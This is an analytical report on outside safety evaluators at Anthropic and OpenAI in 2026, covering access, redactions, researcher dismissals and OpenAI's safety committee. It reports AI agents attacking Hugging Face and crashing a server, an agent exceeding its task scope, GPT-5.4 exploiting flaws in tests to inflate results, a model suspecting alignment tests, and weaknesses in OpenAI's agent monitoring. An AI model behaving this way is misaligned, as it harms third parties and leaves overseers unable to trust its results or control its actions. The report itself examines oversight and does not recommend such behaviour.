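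**Access.** Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This could matter as much as the system access, because an evaluator who works only from documents has to know which ones to ask for. Company hardware also makes it easier for Anthropic to keep sensitive material on its own premises. Security is a reasonable concern, because attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public AI models earlier in 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

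METR may publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's prior approval. OpenAI, by comparison, reserved the right to approve what outside testers of GPT-5 published.

Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrowly defined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. A later and fuller Reuters report described the same three kinds of material as off limits to METR altogether. If METR can read the material and only has to leave it out of its report, its conclusions can still take it into account, but a fault in material METR cannot read may go unnoticed. Privileged information could also turn out to be a broad category after an incident, when a company's lawyers are likely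 to be involved in much of the internal investigation.

**Comment.** METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. This should make Anthropic more reluctant to interpret the redaction categories too broadly. But the public would still have to decide whom to believe without seeing the redacted passage.

The terms for METR are the most generous of three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

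| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly scoped investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator can publicly challenge |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of an earlier risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. This puts SecureBio in an awkward position, because the company it is criticising will decide whether it gets them. There may be good reasons to restrict what anyone publishes about biological weapons, but everyone in the first tier needs approval to publish, and the requirement isn't limited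 to dangerous details.

Anthropic is also working on an arrangement with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. It would cover model evaluations, adversarial testing (attempts to make a model misbehave) and assessments of whether models behave as intended. Anthropic is in talks with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July. Anthropic says all its partnerships except the one with METR are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

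### What METR has published since

On 20 October, METR published a review of the August report's section on misalignment. On 5 November, it published two documents about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said the research behind the November assessment began well before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it. METR had not listed a report by the embedded team by 5 November. The November documents are still the best available evidence of how Anthropic treats an outside finding it might prefer to play down.

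The dispute was about a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which the company reaches when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version that METR had read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

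Besides criticizing the wording, METR held that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

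For the longer assessment, Anthropic gave METR internal data over about eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, and METR also interviewed staff. Anthropic combines its models' benchmark results into a single score, and METR estimated that since October 2025 this score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that a faster build-up of training compute did not explain the acceleration and thought that AI itself accounted for most of it. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This figure came from informal polls and interviews, so it deserves some of the caution METR had urged about Anthropic's survey in May.

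Readers can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, a much broader right than it has under the October terms. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, report that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

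"We redacted a lot," McCandlish wrote in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk that worried METR. This is a serious argument, especially for critics who want AI development to slow down. But the redactions also protected Anthropic's business while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

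The embedded team's first report should therefore be a useful test. An explanation of why research has sped up doesn't need to include customer data, legal advice or a model's architecture, so if Anthropic keeps to the categories it announced, METR should be able to publish much more of this kind of evidence than it could in November.

Anthropic changed its position on the threshold soon after METR's reports. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a 10 November filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in which Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had seen from current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, it had written that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points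 out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

METR may have contributed to the change. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, had said publicly that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already, as quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But Anthropic had warned in an earlier version of the filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to be careful about what it tells investors. METR could have changed Anthropic's mind, sped up the change or made no difference. The change was to a statement about risk, and there is no public sign that Anthropic postponed a model because of it.

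### No known right to delay, to an answer or to appeal

If the embedded team discovers a week before a launch that a model can evade Anthropic's monitoring, it can warn the responsible staff at once and publish an assessment after Anthropic has reviewed it for redactions. The announced terms do not let METR postpone the launch in the meantime, or take the finding to the board or to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors. They also do not require Anthropic to answer the finding in writing. The full agreement could contain such rights, though Anthropic would have had good reason to announce them.

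METR is therefore at level 1 on the scale of standing, where an outsider may examine and publish. Its access and freedom to publish are exceptional for that level. SecureBio falls slightly short of level 1 because it can examine but needs permission to publish. Anthropic has sometimes behaved as if METR were at level 2, for example when it revised risk reports during a review or when McCandlish replied in public. But Anthropic did so voluntarily, and it could choose differently when acting on an objection would mean giving up more.

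Charnock and colleagues propose a way to close some of this gap. A senior employee would be formally accountable for reviewing the evaluators' findings, and the developer would publish which recommendations it will adopt and how. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's trust. METR would still have no veto, but it would have something close to a right to an answer and could appeal, though only to a body within the company's own structure.

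Informal warnings are probably METR's strongest means of influence for now. Engineers may fix a fault quickly when someone working alongside them finds it, and managers may anticipate METR's next report as Pettit's writers anticipate their editor. The public could see this influence only if METR recorded what it raised and what happened next.

### Bank examiners, and the size of the team

When Anthropic announced the terms, it repeated Amodei's comparison of the evaluators to resident bank examiners. The comparison works for access, because an examiner who is there every day can see how a bank makes its decisions, which the bank might describe quite differently in an annual report. Charnock and colleagues observe that on-site review is also normal in nuclear power and in food and drug manufacturing.

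The comparison with bank examiners works less well for authority. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot choose the regulator's staff. METR is at Anthropic by invitation and has no regulator behind it, so if Anthropic disagrees with a finding, METR can only try to persuade the company or the public.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected to the comparison because of the team's size. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag. He said large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and processes that have been examined for decades. He expects METR's team to use most of its capacity just to keep up with internal documents, and wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable. Others in the security industry were more enthusiastic. John Strand, owner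 of Black Hills Information Security, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

Krell is right that six people can't certify that a company of this size is safe. But they can find important problems without examining everything. In METR's pilot, a single employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in three weeks. A problem found by a small team matters as much as one found by a large team, but a small team's failure to find problems is much weaker evidence that there are none. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* says METR has promised to describe its scope, access and limitations in its report. That should help readers distinguish areas that nobody examined from areas where evaluators looked and found no problem.

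More staff would do less to address the worry that Anthropic chooses its own reviewers. Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent, so they cannot, for example, hold its shares or take its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR looks strong by this standard. Donors pledged it around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and it accepts no payment for its evaluations. However, developers do give it access and tokens, the units in which they meter the use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*.

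Anthropic therefore has little control over METR's budget but a great deal over its access, which METR needs to do this work. METR published unwelcome conclusions in May and November, which suggests that this dependence has not yet made it timid. A subtler problem is that Anthropic can favour critics whose general outlook it shares. The public would never learn what an uninvited evaluator might have found, and this would change only if someone other than Anthropic chose the evaluators.

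### The arrangement in five facts

| Question | METR's embedded team at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays it? | Anthropic chose METR. Donors fund METR, which takes no fee but receives access and tokens from developers. |
| What can it see? | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, with restrictions on customer data, privileged information and model architecture. |
| What may it publish? | Its own assessments without approval, subject to narrow redactions that it can dispute in public. |
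| What must Anthropic do when it objects? | Nothing, under the terms made public. |
| What has changed as a result? | Nothing yet that the public can trace to the embedded team. Anthropic revised risk reports during METR's earlier reviews, but no delayed or altered release has come to light. |

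## Outside evaluators at OpenAI

Outside researchers worked in OpenAI's offices in July and August 2026, two months before Anthropic announced METR's embedded team. They tested OpenAI's monitoring and investigated its best-known incident, and OpenAI says it fixed faults they found. But OpenAI controlled what outsiders could see and publish much more tightly than Anthropic later did. It gave up only some of that control in the agreements it signed in November.

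### The monitoring pilot

From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, tested the system that OpenAI uses to catch misbehaviour by its own agents. They could read internal code and documentation and speak to some of the technical staff. They had OpenAI employees with them on site and worked on company devices that never left the premises, CNA reported.

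The two researchers found several weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. OpenAI told them it had since patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood did not verify this. Anthropic had left a similar gap after Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4. OpenAI was also expanding its system during the exercise, and the researchers assessed it as it stood on or before 21 July.

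METR and Redwood published only a broad summary, on 22 October, ten weeks after they finished. They had good reason not to publish 61 pages on how to get around a monitoring system, and according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, they said the pilot was never meant to make the system fully transparent to the public. The rule about redactions is harder to defend. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed, as they could in some earlier evaluations. Disclosing that a passage was missing would help an attacker little, and it would have helped readers judge how far to trust the rest. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

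If OpenAI's account of the patches is right, the pilot is the clearest case in 2026 of outsiders changing something at the company. They changed how OpenAI supervises agents it already uses internally, which could prevent real harm but isn't a release decision.

### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood also investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that these analysis agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

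More time would have let people read more of the records themselves. It would not have solved everything, because Greenblatt also admitted that researchers lack good ways to understand what large groups of agents are doing and why. In late July, METR had published an outline of the questions a thorough outside investigation should answer and the access it might need, according to its list of posts. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the investigators described their own work as "brief".

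Even so, the investigators' report in late August showed the public how large the attack was and how badly the agents had behaved. OpenAI deserves credit for letting the investigators in and for extending the visit. But it was not obliged to grant either extension, and if it had refused the second and third visits, the investigators would have had to publish after only two days' work or not at all.

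RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, says that OpenAI also changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public information, while the researchers maintained that the main conclusions stayed the same. Protecting trade secrets can justify removing a technical detail, but it is a poor reason to change the tone or emphasis, which largely determine how worried a reader will be.

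### Negotiating over the right to publish

Amodei said in September that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". Yet Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish on 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The Indian Express published the Reuters report as *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

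OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether OpenAI had made major redactions. The summer pilot did not follow that practice. OpenAI may have settled the pilot's terms before it adopted the practice, or it may make exceptions. An evaluator negotiating a contract would want to know which.

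OpenAI started with broad control over what outside evaluators could disclose. Excerpts from older contracts, which the company released in 2025, required its approval before publication and defined confidential information to include the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the contract. One excerpt let researchers publish without approval if their results came from a version that OpenAI had already made generally available. An evaluator with unfavorable findings about an unreleased model could therefore publish them without approval only after the release, when they could no longer affect the launch.

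An evaluator who sits in on OpenAI's research could later work for a competitor, so trade secrets are a real concern. Reuters reported that the companies were considering having employees observe embedded teams, and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Both measures seem reasonable for protecting secrets, but the first would make private conversations with staff difficult and the second would strain a field with few qualified people. A person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that the information evaluators need to judge a model's risk can overlap with what developers regard as crucial intellectual property. According to RBC-Ukraine, more than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for auditors from company retaliation.

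### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. In a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), the company said it dismissed them because an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also referred to a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything the three had described, and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns.

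Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but that it did not specify what he had said or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He suspected the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

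Balesni, who also worked on the investigation, gave a similar account. He said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers' open letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

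Jasmine Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her over access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether the company had allowed the researchers' contact with outsiders. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes the first report, by The Wall Street Journal, in which people familiar with the matter said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said their misconduct went further. The researchers replied that they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Korbak later said the company had accused him of using "unsanctioned channels".

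A report in late October added that OpenAI had been looking for the source of a leak about its Astra model. Its security officers allegedly found that the researchers had set some messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. The researchers deny the leak. Disappearing messages can hide misconduct, but they are also an ordinary security precaution, so they are weak evidence that the researchers leaked anything. OpenAI has not published its evidence and METR declined to comment, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

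Korbak and Balesni feared that the company would use their dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but METR was among the four organisations it chose in November. The dismissals could still do less visible harm, because an embedded evaluator relies on employees to point out problems, and an employee who has watched OpenAI dismiss METR's main contact may keep quiet. Jasmine Wang said she worried that staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". This could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because its staff do not know the grounds either.

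A clear written rule on what employees may tell evaluators, and through which channels, would help both sides. The researchers' letter asked for "well-defined internal procedures" of this kind, and an OpenAI research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, KJZZ reported.

### The agreements of November 2026

OpenAI announced its first group of embedded assessors on 16 November. Depending on the assessment, they may receive source code, training data, checkpoints and monitoring records, and may talk to the researchers and engineers responsible for the work. Their tasks and terms differ considerably:

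| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and records, and staff whom OpenAI selects | Two reports, after redaction |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, has preliminary agreement | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redaction |
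| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether trained models behave as intended | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance | Findings, after redaction |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, to find and correct faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds |

Apollo's agreement has the most detailed public terms. Mowshowitz reports from Apollo's announcement that a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months. Press coverage of the other three agreements gave no end date. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are specific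 enough that Apollo could disprove one, which makes the assessment more useful than a general verdict on whether OpenAI is careful.

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property. It may also redact confidential information from the reports, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction limits its conclusions, which is a clear improvement on the summer pilot.

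The rule about conversations with employees is more restrictive. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that one stage of training rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or if Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. But OpenAI also decides which records Apollo receives, so it could decline to attest to the engineer's statement and withhold the data that would confirm it. Apollo could then report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions. A refusal would probably attract attention, so OpenAI has some reason not to refuse lightly.

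METR has more freedom but a narrower scope. It can set its own priorities and choose its searches and experiments, but only on the training run that OpenAI selected. The largest run is a sensible place to look for dangerous behaviour, and METR will look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, but a fault in another run could go unnoticed. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive" than the alignment assessment METR had proposed in October.

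Goodfire fits the role of outside critic least well. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, and OpenAI describes its own researchers as the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work, though he was glad that OpenAI was getting the help. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal is a point in favour of Goodfire's independence. Still, its main task is to help OpenAI improve its models, which is different from challenging a release.

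### How far the terms fall short of the promise

Altman had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". But Apollo can question only staff on an approved list, while an employee can ask a colleague on another team about a problem. If someone outside the list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

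Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees matter because they "help you find your blind spots". Employees who have to contact OpenAI's approved list through official channels are also less likely to report something embarrassing.

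Korbak drew the distinction differently, saying auditors needed real employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He accused OpenAI of quietly retreating from Altman's promise. He has a personal dispute with the company, but the published terms support his point about access. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary pact between the government and AI companies, without mentioning Altman's promise. He hoped the first phase would lead to something broader.

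OpenAI has defended its approach. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models, chosen because these mattered most to the claims being tested. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

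Ahmad's reply is partly convincing. An assessor with the training records and a precise question may learn more about one danger than an employee with Slack access but no particular plan. But OpenAI defines the questions and selects the material, so the arrangement works best for dangers the company already recognises.

The absence of a standard is a weaker excuse. Anthropic had no agreed standard either when it gave METR access close to that of its own risk assessors a month earlier. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also lists detailed proposals that METR had published for assessing alignment, control and the acceleration of AI research. OpenAI could reasonably disagree with these proposals or want to try a smaller version first, but then the limits reflect its own judgement about risk and secrecy, which it could explain. Its promise to deepen access will be easy to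 check in the next phase by seeing whether the list of approved staff has grown or been dropped.

### Training and internal use come first, release second

The November assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use", as OpenAI put it in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz. They give none of the four organisations a formal role in deciding whether a model should go on sale.

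Looking at these earlier stages makes sense because the Hugging Face attack took place during a test. METR has moved in this direction. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it assessed developers as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals "rather than tied to public releases".

A fault that Apollo or METR finds during training could also affect the release, because that training produces the model OpenAI sells, but only if OpenAI's staff take the finding seriously. If Apollo concluded in its second month that training had rewarded deception, the announced terms would not require OpenAI to answer in writing, retrain the model or postpone its launch. The terms also give Apollo no route to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI's safety decisions. Apollo could warn the people it works with and later publish a redacted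 report, possibly after the launch.

That puts Apollo and METR at level 1 on the scale of standing. Both have examined upcoming releases under separate arrangements. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI deployed it. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists tests of the same model for strategic deception and sabotage, which included pre-release checkpoints. According to ITPro, OpenAI has said it will keep using outsiders to evaluate models that are deployed or soon will be, so the embedded work supplements this testing.

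### Whether earlier outside tests changed a release

OpenAI claimed in 2025 that outside assessments had "shaped deployment decisions". The best-supported example is the review of its methods for testing gpt-oss. METR published its own summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up, which provides some evidence beyond OpenAI's word. Better estimates could have led OpenAI to withhold the model, but the company released it, and the published examples don't show that the advice changed the timing or terms of the release.

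OpenAI invited biology experts to try versions of GPT-5 and of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. These versions would answer any request. The experts tried their own scenarios and scored how much the model would help a novice and an expert like themselves. This was a useful check because an automated test may not distinguish vague advice from instructions that someone could follow in a laboratory. OpenAI says the results formed part of its overall assessment for both launches, but it does not identify a safeguard that it added or a launch that it delayed because of the scores.

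Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation received early access to ChatGPT Agent and later found two security flaws in the released version, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI credits such collaborations with stronger safeguards. That is a concrete benefit, but people were already using the product when the testers found the flaws, and the account of the improvement again comes from OpenAI.

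Outside evaluators have had a clearer effect on the evidence used in release decisions. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes two examples. METR's first results suggested that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. METR's reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the tests, and reduced the estimate to about six hours. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on purpose by suggesting that high scores might block its deployment, and the model still answered correctly. That was reassuring, but Apollo also found reason for caution in the model's reasoning, which showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison samples. Apollo could find these signs only because it had access to the reasoning.

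These examples make it plausible that outside evidence sometimes changes what OpenAI's decision-makers believe, but they don't show that it has changed their decisions. To show that, OpenAI would have to publish what an evaluator recommended before a release and what the company then did differently. It partly did this for the gpt-oss method, so it could presumably do it for a release.

In the autumn OpenAI decided not to release Astra's planned successor because the new agent had not stayed within the scope of its tasks, ITPro reported. The decision followed internal tests, and there is no public sign that an outside evaluator prompted it.

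### The arrangement in five facts

| Question | The four embedded assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays them? | OpenAI chose all four. It generally offers assessors payment that does not depend on their results. METR accepts only access and tokens. |
| What can they see? | Selected models, records and systems, which differ by assessor. OpenAI chooses the staff who may speak to Apollo and approves Transluce's contacts in advance. |
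| What may they publish? | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information. Apollo can explain how redactions limit its conclusions, but needs confirmation before it publishes what employees told it. |
| What must OpenAI do when they object? | Nothing, under the terms made public. |
| What has changed as a result? | Nothing yet that the public can trace to the November agreements. OpenAI says it patched weaknesses that METR and Redwood found in the summer pilot, and no release is known to have changed. |

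## Boards that can stop a release: OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust

A committee at the nonprofit that controls OpenAI can make the company delay a model's release, whereas Apollo and METR, under the announced terms, can only warn OpenAI that the model is dangerous. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the company's directors but has no known say over a particular model. Neither the committee nor the trust quite fits the definition of an outside critic, because their members help govern the developer, even though they need not work for it.

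### From the advisory group to the committee

OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of it and can appoint and remove all of its directors. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation goes to Altman or his designee, who decides. The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, can overrule that decision.

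The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI states this power most clearly. Attorney General Rob Bonta supervises charities with assets in California, and OpenAI wanted him not to object to its October 2025 restructuring. Under the memorandum, the safety committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where the company's risk thresholds would permit the release.

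Suppose a model scores just below the High threshold for biological weapons, and both the advisory group and Altman approve it. The committee could still hold it back if its members thought the tests had missed a route to harm. Without that power, OpenAI could largely determine the committee's decisions in advance, because it writes the thresholds and runs most of the tests.

The memorandum also limits the reasons directors may use. On safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and ignore shareholders' financial interests. Daniels and Sabin's relevance condition would similarly exclude lost sales as a reason.

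These terms are also harder to abandon than an evaluator's contract. Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and disputes under it go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority. When OpenAI agreed to the terms, Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, read them as giving the committee a "pretty active role", according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

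The memorandum calls for a separate contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, but OpenAI has not published that contract. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocates who follow the restructuring, notes that OpenAI has never explained what counts as a safety or security action. The April 2025 Preparedness Framework predates the memorandum, so an employee who planned a launch from the framework alone would not learn that the committee can stop a model that meets the thresholds.

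### Who sits on the committee

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He cannot be a director of the company, but he may attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. In September 2024 the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, according to thevergetoday's *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*. Altman had been a member but had left by then.

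The Foundation oversees the company, but in early September 2026 Not For Private Gain found that every Foundation director except Kolter was also a director of the company. Two of them, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards in July, and each runs a business that OpenAI presents on its website as a customer. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The memorandum's remedy is annual training for these directors on their duties to each board, given by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

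Overlap between the boards has an advantage, since directors of the company know what it plans to launch and which questions to ask. Separating the boards also would not remove the financial conflict. The Foundation's stake is worth close to $200 billion, so a director who sits only on the Foundation's board still looks after a charity whose wealth depends on OpenAI's success.

The attorneys general wanted some separation between the Foundation's board and the company's. The terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who were not on the company's board, including the committee's chair. On 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, OpenAI announced that Paul Christiano would join the Foundation's board and the committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds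 AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation described him as a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he appears to be the second director that Delaware required.

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on model evaluations for the US government. He has warned of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control over AI, and said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*. Given these views, he seems more likely than most members to ask for a delay, but he would still need his colleagues' support. He remains a government adviser but will recuse himself in that role from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

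The committee's members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had dedicated staff. The company is supposed to provide the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in court that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to play down the committee. Still, a part-time committee without its own analysts would have to rely heavily on tests and summaries from the people whose decision it is reviewing.

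### The delays Kolter described in court

Kolter testified in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of models, and that its questions or requests for more data before its final review had delayed models on many other occasions. He said the company had not pushed back.

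No evaluator at OpenAI or Anthropic has a comparable record. Kolter was under oath, but OpenAI had an interest in showing that its nonprofit had real power. In the testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes, he does not identify the models, the length of the delays or the committee's reasons. A week's delay to wait for a late report would be much weaker evidence of power than a three-month delay to rebuild a safeguard. It is also unclear why the committee met no resistance. OpenAI's executives may respect it, or it may have asked only for delays that caused them little trouble.

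The committee also can't act on a problem it doesn't know about. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The committee's remit includes development as well as release, so it could have intervened. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation into the attack. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anybody had told the committee about the earlier failures.

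### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and planned to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it had dropped the plan. The committee has the power to force this sort of decision, which came less than three weeks after Christiano's appointment.

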